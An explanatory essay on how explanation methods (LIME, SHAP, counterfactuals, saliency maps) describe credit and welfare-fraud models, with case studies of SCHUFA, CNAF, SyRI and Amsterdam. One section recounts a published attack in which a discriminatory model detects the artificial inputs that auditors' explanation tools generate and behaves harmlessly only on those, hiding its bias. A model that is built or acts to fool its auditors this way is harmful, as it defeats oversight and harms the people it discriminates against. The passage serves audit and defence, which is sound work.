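A bank that chooses an opaque model still has to give refused applicants a reason. Software can produce one in seconds, but nobody can follow the model's calculation, so the bank cannot check the reason against it. A model small enough to fit in a table makes it easier to see what such software does and where it goes wrong.

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a model that uses only two facts, income and missed payments. The four possible types of applicant are equally common, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 50.

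| | No missed payments | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 60 | 40 |
| High income | 90 | 30 |

A dentist with a high income and missed payments scores 30, so the bank refuses him. A high income raises the score by 30 points for people who pay on time but lowers it by 10 for people with missed payments. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one input depends on another. The bank may want to investigate why its model does this, and a good explanation of the dentist's case should at least not obscure the interaction.

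### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It needs no access to the inside of the model and works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's file, each with some facts changed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the real file.
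4. Fit a short formula that reproduces the scores as closely as possible, especially for the copies with large weights.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's score for copy z, g(z) is the formula's score for it, π(z) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for long formulas. The formula is usually a sum in which each fact adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and these points are the explanation.

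The dentist's file has only four different copies. If all four count equally, the formula gives +10 for a high income and −40 for missed payments. If each changed fact cuts a copy's weight to a third, it gives 0 and −50. If only the copies closest to his file count, it gives −10 and −60. Missed payments are the main reason in all three cases, but whether his income helped or hurt him depends on how the copies are weighted, which he never sees.

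All of these results are calculated correctly. The −10 is the effect of a high income for someone with missed payments, and the +10 is the average of that effect and the 30 points a high income adds for everyone else. The formula can also fit badly. With equal weights, it would give the dentist himself 40 points instead of 30. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a short sum may not be faithful when the model is very irregular near the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result.

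LIME is more useful to developers than to loan applicants, who have no way to test its explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. A developer can test such a finding by deleting the word and running the program again.

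### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributes. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to the inputs of a model and called the method SHAP. It starts from the average score and divides the difference between that average and the applicant's score among the inputs. The share of input i is

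φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The terms are:

- n is the number of inputs, two in this case.
- S is a group of inputs that does not contain i. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one.
- |S| is the number of inputs in S.
- v(S) is the average score when only the applicant's values for the inputs in S are known. The software fills in the rest from other people's files.
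- The exclamation mark means multiplying all whole numbers down to 1, so 3! is 6. By convention, 0! is 1.

The last bracket is the difference that learning input i makes once the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is one half for each possible S.

| What is known about the dentist | Average score |
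|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 |
| High income | 60 |
| Missed payments | 35 |
| Both | 30 |

Income raises the score from 55 to 60 if it comes first and lowers it from 35 to 30 if it comes second. The average of +5 and −5 is 0, so income's attribution is 0. Missed payments lower the score by 20 if they come first and by 30 if they come second, so their attribution is −25. Adding both attributions to the starting score gives the final score, since 55 + 0 − 25 = 30.

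Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum, only Shapley values combine it with two other reasonable properties. An absent input gets no credit, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. They also showed that LIME produces Shapley values if its copies get particular weights, and many programs calculate SHAP this way. Calculating the full sum is rarely possible, because with 30 inputs there are more than 500 million groups for each input.

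The dentist's attribution of 0 for income is an average over comparisons with different people. It doesn't mean that his income made no difference, though he would naturally read it that way. With a low income he would have scored 40. He gets −10 for income when compared with a low earner who has missed payments, and +10 when compared with one who pays on time. If the bank compares him only with the two types it approves, he gets +5 for income and −50 for missed payments.

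SHAP also gives an income attribution of 0 to a low earner with missed payments, whose score is 10 points higher than the dentist's. It attributes the difference to missed payments, which lower the low earner's score by 15 points and the dentist's by 25. An auditor who looked only at the income attributions of people with missed payments would wrongly conclude that the model ignores their income.

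### Counterfactual explanations

The dentist may care less about how to divide 25 points than about what would have got him the loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed answering the second question. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she earns £30,000 and would have approved it if she earned £45,000.

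To find such a statement, software searches for an altered file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the new score is from the target, and d measures how far the new file is from the real one. The software raises λ, the weight given to reaching the target, until the score is close enough. To calculate d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This favours explanations that change only a few facts.

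Without missed payments, the dentist would score 90 and get the loan, while with a low income he would score 40 and still be refused. The counterfactual therefore concerns missed payments. Unlike the attributions, it depends on the limit of 50, and it is the kind of information that the EU court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. But he cannot undo a missed payment, and he cannot learn from the counterfactual how long the bank will count it.

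A poor measure of distance can produce nonsensical explanations. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. When the distance measure ignored how much each input normally varies, the search changed one student's earlier grade average to −1.6 and another's to 8.4. The search changed exam scores and left earlier grades alone when it used the measure they recommend.

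For the two black students in the example, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network used race. For the white students, it changed only the exam score. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the network ignored race.

| Explanation | What the dentist learns | What he does not learn |
|---|---|---|
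| LIME, all copies equal | Missed payments −40, high income +10 | His high income lowered his own score |
| LIME, closest copies only | Missed payments −60, high income −10 | A high income helps people who pay on time |
| SHAP | Missed payments −25, income 0 | His income had any effect, or what score he needed |
| Counterfactual | Without missed payments he would have got the loan | His income had any effect |

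### When two methods disagree

Data scientists often run into such contradictions. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 of them at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal for which one method showed a bankruptcy counting against the applicant and another showed it counting in his favour.

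Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data about criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They measured whether two methods chose the same top inputs, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. On the defendants' data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP both worked with patches of the image and agreed well. Their rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Two methods that worked pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001.

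A second group, of researchers and engineers, saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to choose which to rely on. In 86% of their answers, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, but its popularity does not show that it correctly explains the decision about a particular applicant.

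Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question, because each method measures something different. The differences come from choices that users rarely see, such as which people to compare the applicant with, how to fill in an absent input and how far the neighbourhood extends. The dentist's results support this, since every figure for his income was correct for some comparison. A bank still has to choose a comparison. A refused applicant wants to know what would happen if his own file were different, and an average over other people's files does not show that. Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution. If the bank recorded these choices before seeing any results, it could not pick the most convenient explanation afterwards.

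Correlated inputs cause a further problem. Suppose income and savings nearly always rise together, and one model relies on income while an equally accurate one relies on savings. If the bank switches models, the ranking of inputs has to change to stay true of the model in use. A ranking that stays the same must either be false for one of the models or leave income and savings tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general result that, when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning without ties. It proposes combining the attributions of many models. The combined attributions are stable and show which inputs matter for the task, but a refused applicant needs to know how the model that scored him used those inputs.

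The explanation also depends on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions and found that their attributions differed. A bank that replaced its model could therefore refuse the same person for a different main reason, even if his file had not changed.

Some researchers try to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that different methods give more similar results. This makes the bank's work easier, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to interactions and correlated inputs, then looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree. In the dentist's case, it would help to separate applicants with missed payments from the rest. Within his group, a high income always lowers the score, and every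 method would show this.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest bank could use a discriminatory model and still get harmless-looking explanations. They built models that decided by race alone, using data on criminal defendants and on crime in American communities, and one that judged German loan applicants by gender alone.

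LIME and SHAP both make altered copies of a file by changing some facts and leaving others. The copies often describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 22 years of credit history. Slack and colleagues exploited this by training a second program to detect these unrealistic files. Their system decided by race or gender if a file looked real and used a harmless input if it looked artificial, so the explanation methods mostly sampled the harmless behaviour.

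LIME ranked a harmless input first in nearly all test cases. SHAP was harder to fool, especially when the attack used two harmless inputs, but it still missed the real reason in most cases. But to fool SHAP, the system had to depart from the original discriminatory rule for some real people, because it misclassified their files as artificial. A model designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor should not announce which method she will use.

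Because the system discriminates against real people, an auditor would do better to compare its decisions for real men and women, which would expose the bias at once. Wachter and colleagues likewise expect large-scale statistics to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions. A regulator who accepts SHAP charts as proof of fairness is relying on the wrong evidence.

### Saliency maps that ignore the model

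For images, an explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanation methods by replacing the weights of trained image models with random ones, layer by layer. This destroys what a model has learned, so its explanations should change completely. The saliency maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any picture without using a trained model. The maps from two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, did change.

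In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a model to memorise them. Some maps still highlighted the digit well enough to satisfy a casual viewer. A doctor could similarly see a neatly outlined organ and believe the model had analysed it, even if the model had learned nothing about disease.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the result depends on the images. The paper used constructed pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. Ordinary photographs often have only one obvious object, so a random model and a trained one can produce similar maps for different reasons. A failed test is therefore a strong warning but not proof that a method is useless everywhere.

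Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model and took the low similarity between the maps before and after as a sign that the highlighted regions were the ones the model actually uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Better software would not have stopped the dentist from misreading his income attribution of 0. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of mistake is unavoidable for a large family of methods, including SHAP. The proof covers every method with two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average, and if a model adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on that input's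 effect.

The proof shows that, for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant's file, some model has both. Someone who learns only that income received an attribution of −10 cannot tell whether earning more would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Without knowing more about the model, they have no guarantee of guessing better than a coin toss. The result applies to models flexible enough to change slope in different places, including ordinary neural networks, but not to linear models.

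The models in the proof may be special constructions, and attributions might be more reliable for a bank's real model. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on the three image datasets. The experiment used only 20 cases per dataset, so it cannot show how often SHAP would mislead a particular bank's customers.

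Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this mistake. The study concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the survival results.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues extended the argument to other kinds of explanation in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026). They call an explanation informative if it rules out some way the model might treat other cases that the decision alone does not rule out. For decision trees of unlimited depth, neither SHAP nor an ordinary counterfactual is informative, and collecting explanations for many applicants does not help, because such a model's decision can change abruptly with a small change in the input. The dentist might be told that he would get the loan with an income of €70,000, while the same model would refuse him at €70,100.

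The same explanations become informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple, for example that its trees have limited depth. They may still reveal very little, since the proof for trees with 20 levels needs more than a million cases to guarantee any difference. A counterfactual is informative even for a complex model if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because then no smaller change would have led to approval. Most search software does not guarantee this.

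Günther and colleagues therefore recommend adding facts about the model to the explanation. The bank could tell the dentist that he would have been approved at any income above €70,000, provided it has checked this. They still consider ordinary explanations useful to developers as hints. Their proofs cover only tabular data, but they strengthen Rudin's case for readable models, because an explanation's reliability depends on the model being fairly simple to begin with.

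### Four checks and what a bad result looks like

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it looks reasonable to a person, without being faithful. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) draws this distinction for legal texts, where a fluent but false reason could easily persuade a reader. Asking staff whether an explanation makes sense therefore tests only its plausibility. A bank can test faithfulness in four ways:

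| Check | How to run it | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove inputs | Blank out the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and run the model again | The score changes no more than when random inputs are blank |
| Randomise the model | Replace the learned weights with random numbers and explain the same case | The explanation stays nearly the same |
| Repeat the method | Explain the same case with new random samples and other sensible settings | The main reason or its sign changes |
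| Use a known answer | Explain a model whose calculation is public or that the bank built for the purpose | The explanation does not match the calculation |

The bank can test the explanation by keeping only one input or by removing it. If it keeps only the dentist's missed payments and averages over income, the score is 35 and he is still refused, so the missed payments are sufficient for the refusal. If it blanks out the missed payments instead, the score rises to 60 and he gets the loan. Both results support the explanation that missed payments were the main reason. Blanking out his income moves the score by 5 points even though its attribution is 0, which is a small warning sign about the explanation.

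In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each failed a basic faithfulness test in 6% of cases on Californian house prices. On wine quality, where the 11 chemical measurements are correlated, SHAP failed in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%. On a stricter score based on the order of the inputs, where random attributions would get about 0, SHAP got 0.63 for house prices and 0.29 for wine. So the attributions contained real information, but a customer who relied on the exact order for wine would often have been misled.

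The sign of an attribution can be less reliable than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed 116 internal features of a language model and measured the effects. The size of the SHAP values had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effects, but their signs did not reliably match the direction of the effects. Explaining a loan decision is a different use of SHAP, but a bank that tells people a fact counted in their favour should still check the direction separately.

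A file with inputs removed is no longer a normal file, and the test result depends on what the bank puts in the gaps. An explanation method that fills gaps in the same way as the test has an unfair advantage. Different measures of faithfulness also give conflicting results, so *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) used several to compare the quality of explanations for men and women. The bank should also use several measures and report the results by group, because explanations that are faithful on average may be worse for some customers.

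Randomising the weights suits neural networks best. In a good result, as *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) shows, the rank correlation between the old and new explanations falls close to 0 once the last layer is random and stays there. The bank should measure the correlation rather than compare the pictures by eye, because Adebayo and colleagues found maps that still showed the outline of a bird after the signed ranking of the pixels had become unrelated to the original.

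Repeating the method matters most for LIME because it draws its altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several sources of uncertainty in LIME that a single run does not show. If ten runs give the dentist's income a positive weight six times and a negative weight four times, the bank should not tell him that his income helped.

The bank could test its explanation software on a model whose correct explanation is known, such as a points table like SCHUFA's. Because the score is a sum of points, each input's SHAP value should equal the person's points for that criterion minus the average points for it. If the software gives a different value, the bank has set it up wrongly or used too few samples. For a harder test, the bank could build a model with a deliberate fault, such as refusing everybody from a certain postcode, and see whether the explanation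 reveals it. Software that passes on a simple model may still fail on a complex one, but if it fails on the simple model, the bank has a good reason to stop.

### Asking the model directly

The most reliable way to find out what would happen if a fact were different is to change it and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and calculated how many runs it can take. For a model with ten inputs whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The method never reports a change that large when none is possible. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a large tree-based model with 5,000 runs in under three seconds on a 2016 laptop, so a bank can easily do 20,000 runs, though the number needed grows quickly as more inputs change together.

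In the dentist's case, three extra runs reveal the whole model. The bank could truthfully write that he scored 30 and needed 50, that he would have scored 90 without missed payments, and that a lower income would not have got him the loan. A model with 40 inputs has too many combinations to try, so the bank would have to choose the changes that matter to applicants, such as paying off a debt or correcting a wrong entry.

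Even a correct counterfactual may stop being valid when the model is retrained. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives the example of an applicant who needs to earn £5,000 more to be approved under one model and £15,000 more under another that is equally accurate. If the bank retrains its model while she is working towards the lower figure, it may refuse her again. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes search methods designed to find counterfactuals that remain valid after retraining, in some cases with a stated probability. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) proposes training the model itself so that the changes people need to make are realistic and within their power.

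These methods help, but they protect only against the changes their designers foresaw. A bank could also promise in the refusal letter to approve the applicant if she meets the stated condition within six months and nothing else in her file has worsened. The bank would then bear the risk of changing its own model and have a good reason to check the explanation before sending it.

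## Showing the whole decision process

A bank that checked only its model before making such a promise could promise too much. Suppose the applicant pays off her debt and her new estimate is 6%, but the bank's software refuses her anyway because a separate rule bars loans to anyone who changed jobs in the past six months. An explanation of the model could not have revealed this rule, because the rule is not in the model. Explanation software describes how the model turned her file into an estimate, but the decision also depends on where the data came from, what limits and rules the bank applied to the estimate, whether anyone read the file, and what the bank does if she objects.

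### The steps from the file to the appeal

For each step, the bank needs a record of what happened to the application and who designed the step. The names in the last column are invented.

| Step | What to record for each application | What somebody had to choose, and who |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Each fact, its source and its date | Which facts to use and which past loans to learn from: the data team |
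| Model output | The estimate and the version of the model | What the model predicts and when to retrain it: the head of risk |
| Cut-offs and business rules | The limit that day and every rule that applied | The 10% limit and the job rule: the head of consumer lending |
| Human review | Who read the file, what they saw, what they decided and why | Which files go to staff and whether staff may overrule the model: the head of operations |
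| Notice | The letter, its date and its reasons | How much the letter reveals: the legal department |
| Appeal | The objection, who handled it and the result | Who hears appeals and what they can change: the board |

Choosing the model's task is also part of the decision process. CNAF, the French family benefits agency, uses a model to pick households whose payments its staff should check. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the model looks for overpayments of at least €600 that have lasted at least six months. In a random sample, 18% of files had such an overpayment. The agency decided not to look for underpayments as well, because about 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. That is a sensible reason, but a household could not learn about this choice by studying the model's weights.

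The last step, the appeal, is easy to get wrong. Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband describes a man who disputed his SCHUFA score and asked for a review. By his account, SCHUFA replied only that the score was correct and that it could not change it. A reviewer who only repeats the calculation will catch arithmetic errors, which computers rarely make. To catch a false entry or an unreasonable rule, the reviewer must be able to question the data and the limit.

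### What "staff review decisions" can mean

Suppose the bank's software approves every applicant with an estimate below 6% and refuses everyone with an estimate above 15%, as well as anyone who falls under the job rule. Staff get the remaining files, including that of the applicant with the 12% estimate, with a recommendation based on the 10% limit. In one month, 1,000 people apply.

| Route | Applications | Approved | Refused |
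|---|---|---|---|
| Software approves | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Software refuses | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Staff follow the recommendation | 141 | 68 | 73 |
| Staff depart from it | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **675** | **325** |

If the bank writes on its website that "staff review decisions", this is true of 150 applications, or 15% of the total. Staff change the result in nine, or 0.9% of all applications. Most refused applicants can't rely on the statement either, because staff read only 75 of the 325 refused files. The software refused the other 77% by itself.

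Suppose also that 30 of the 250 automatic refusals came from the job rule, and that the model had rated all 30 people below 10%. A letter from the bank listing the inputs that raised their estimates would give them the wrong reason for the refusal, even if every figure in it were correct.

An honest description might read:

> Our software decides 85 of every 100 applications without staff seeing them. Staff decide the other 15 and go against the software's recommendation in about one of them. For about three in four of the people we refuse, nobody has read the file. Some refusals follow from fixed rules, which we list below. If we refuse you, you can ask a loan officer to check your data and reconsider. Last month 20 people asked, and six got the loan.

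A customer could recognise a lack of human oversight from this description, as BEUC wants, but not from the sentence on the website.

Nine departures in 150 files do not prove that staff are careless, since the model may be right about most of the files. Telling clerks to overrule the model more often would raise the number but help nobody. To find out more, the bank could give a random sample of the same files to other clerks without the recommendation. If those clerks disagree with the model in 30 of 150 cases, the recommendation is probably swaying the staff who see it. The bank can also track whether applicants staff approved against the model's advice repay their loans, although with seven such approvals a month this takes a while.

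A model's role can look small or large depending on the total it is compared with. In 2024 CNAF carried out 31.5 million checks, and its model selected 166,000 of them, which is less than 1%. But 92% of all checks were automatic corrections after an exchange of data with other agencies. Of the 91,000 checks in which a sworn inspector went to the household or another site, the model selected 46%, according to CNAF. The agency deserves credit for publishing both percentages, but the 46% does not quite fit its other figures. It also reports that a third of the model's 166,000 checks took place on site, which would be about 55,000, or 61% of the 91,000.

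### When a score counts as the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an argument companies sometimes make, that a score only prepares a decision somebody else makes. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to delete entries she considered false. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

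The EU court considered a finding by the German court that referred the case: banks almost always refused credit to people with low scores. It concluded that where a score "plays a determining role" in granting credit, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by adding a person who always follows the computer's result, but the court did not say how often a lender must follow a score for it to be decisive. In the example, staff follow the model in 73 of the 80 cases where it recommends refusal, or 91%, which a court might or might not call "almost all". The case also concerned a score from a separate company, and many lawyers think that a genuine review by the bank's own staff takes a decision outside Article 22. A bank needs records of how often its staff depart from the model to argue that the score was or was not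 decisive.

In a submission to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations argue that CNAF's score is already a decision about a household (*Mémoire en observations*, 2026). CNAF replies that the score does not decide anything and that inspectors have no direct access to it. However, its software lists the files in order of score. According to minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, which La Quadrature du Net quotes, inspectors check nearly all files in the top 1% and far fewer further down. Hiding the score from inspectors makes little difference if they work through the list from the top. Such a process may have no official cut-off, and the number of inspectors determines how far down the list the checks go.

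CNAF has a fair point that a check is not yet a cut in benefits. Only 7% of the checks prompted by its model end in a finding of fraud, and some reveal that the agency owes the household money. But its own ethics committee saw a "real risk" that a court will treat the process as automated even though a person takes part, according to minutes published by CNAF (2025).

### SyRI, a system the judges could not check

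The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for benefit and tax fraud by combining files from many public bodies. The government told a court that people received points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs. If someone's total reached a cut-off, the system produced a possible hit. Analysts at an inspectorate then examined the hits and could file a risk report.

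The campaigners who sued over SyRI called it a dragnet that used deep learning, while the government called it a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The Hague District Court (2020) wrote that it could not tell whether the government's description was correct, because the government had not disclosed the model, the warning signs or anything else that would let the judges check it. For the same reason, the judges could not assess whether the system was sufficiently protected against bias. This was a serious gap because the government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas.

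The later steps were no clearer to the people concerned. The government announced each project in its official gazette, but no law required it to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report on them. A report could stay in the register for two years without the person's knowledge. The judges found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against such a report. Even people without a report could not know whether the government had handled their data properly.

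The court accepted that fighting fraud justified some intrusion into private life. But it ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The large amount of data and the weak safeguards also contributed to the ruling. The judges left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR.

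The Dutch government had argued that people would change their behaviour if they knew the warning signs. British judges accepted a similar argument in Hurfurt's case about Universal Credit, but they had heard evidence in private and only had to decide whether to release documents. The Dutch government asked judges to approve an entire system without showing them how it worked.

### What outsiders found in Amsterdam

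The city of Amsterdam took the opposite approach with Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications that needed investigation. In January 2023, journalists at Lighthouse Reports asked for its code and documents, and the city complied at once. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' files, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. The journalists published the results in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*.

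Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, the readable kind of model that did well on credit data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) trace most of the trouble to the steps around it:

- **Data:** The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had marked more than half of these as worth investigating, but they normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that these labels were partly subjective. CNAF avoided this problem by training its 2026 model on 12,000 randomly chosen files.
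- **Fairness:** The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The city had chosen to compare these shares and changed the weights of the training cases until they were nearly equal. By another measure, the first version was harder on the Dutch, since 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged had been flagged wrongly, compared with 33.3% of the others.
- **Cut-off:** Anyone with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports suspects that this limit was too low, because the training data contained far more suspicious cases than real life.
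- **Decision to proceed:** A council of welfare recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but opposed the trial itself. The city went ahead and told its elected councillors only in the month it had planned to start.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better at finding applications with problems. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The city stopped the trial that November, after spending roughly €500,000 on development and €35,000 on a consultancy.

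A readable model and a careful bias test did not prevent this result. The model had passed its tests on earlier applications, and the faults appeared only when the city used it on new ones. But openness helped outsiders find out what had gone wrong and notice things the city had missed, such as a higher rate of wrong flags for parents.

Even so, the outsiders did not get a complete picture. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce the results. The two published accounts also disagree about whether people reviewed applications alongside the model during the trial. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first check, so nobody could compare the two. According to the article published by the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications at the same time as the model. A log of who had read which file would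 settle the disagreement.

### Logs, versions, diagrams and tests

A decision log is a dated record of each step in a single case. For the loan applicant, it might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:02 | Credit agency reports two late payments, source: phone company |
| 3 March, 10:02 | Model version 4.2 estimates 12% |
| 3 March, 10:02 | Lending rules version 7, limit 10%: refusal recommended |
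| 3 March, 14:15 | Clerk 31 opens the file and sees the estimate and the recommendation |
| 3 March, 14:17 | Clerk 31 confirms the refusal and gives no reason |
| 4 March | Letter sent, template version 3 |

If the applicant objects that the late payments belong to someone with the same name, the bank can trace them to the phone company and look for other customers with the same problem. A clerk who confirmed the refusal two minutes after opening the file was not necessarily careless, but hundreds of such entries would be a reason to look into how staff work.

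The bank has to decide what to log before anything goes wrong. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, draw on research that divides accountability into giving information, debating it and reaching a judgement. They note that whoever may have to give an account must also decide what information to preserve. The bank should not keep everything, because a log contains personal data and can be used to monitor staff. It should limit access to the log and set a deletion date that leaves enough time for appeals.

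Version numbers are useful only if the bank keeps the old versions. On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code of its current model, which it had previously refused to do, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). This does not help a household understand a check from 2024, when the agency used an older model. La Quadrature du Net asked for that version on 28 January and had not received it when it filed its February brief. The new score also combines two models, one for the months before a reform of income declarations and one for the months after. Their weights change every month until March 2027, so reconstructing a score requires its date as well as the code.

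A process diagram gives an overview that a log of single cases cannot. It should show who is responsible for each step and how many cases take each route. If the bank drew "human review" as one box between "model" and "letter", readers would assume that every file passes through it. Writing the number of cases on each arrow (600, 250 and 150) would show them that most do not. The bank should take these numbers from the log, because staff may not follow the process in the manual.

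To test the whole process, the bank could submit invented applications, some of which might contain late payments that, according to the address in the file, belong to a different person. Testing the model alone would not reveal the error, since 12% is the correct output for that data, so the bank would also check whether the clerk notices the address, whether the letter mentions the late payments, and whether an appeal removes them. If clerks catch two of 20 such errors and appeals catch 15, the bank knows that it should improve the review and that its mistakes harm people who do not appeal.

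Outsiders can use these records only if they can get them. In 2025, the organisation Civio won a case in Spain's Supreme Court, which ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, the software that determines who receives help with energy bills. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard for algorithmic transparency* (2025) reports that the case took seven years. Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025.

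### When several organisations control one step each

The phone company in the log reported the late payments, the credit agency passed on the report, a software firm may have built the model, and the bank set the limit. Each can describe its own part correctly while the applicant still cannot find out why she was refused.

C-634/21 closes one gap by requiring the agency to explain a decisive score. But whether a score is decisive depends on how the lender uses it, which the agency may not know. If one bank follows the score in 98% of cases and another in 60%, the same score could count as a decision at the first bank and only as information at the second. The court did not explain how the agency or the applicant should find out which it is.

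Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband reports that section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which sets requirements for transparency and the use of data in scoring, applies from November 2026. The federation still asks whether the section reliably covers all scores that companies buy from outside providers.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects a record must generally tell anyone it shared the record with. If the phone company admits its mistake, the correction should therefore reach the credit agency and then the bank. But the GDPR does not clearly require the bank to reopen a refusal from three months earlier, and the applicant may not know that she should ask.

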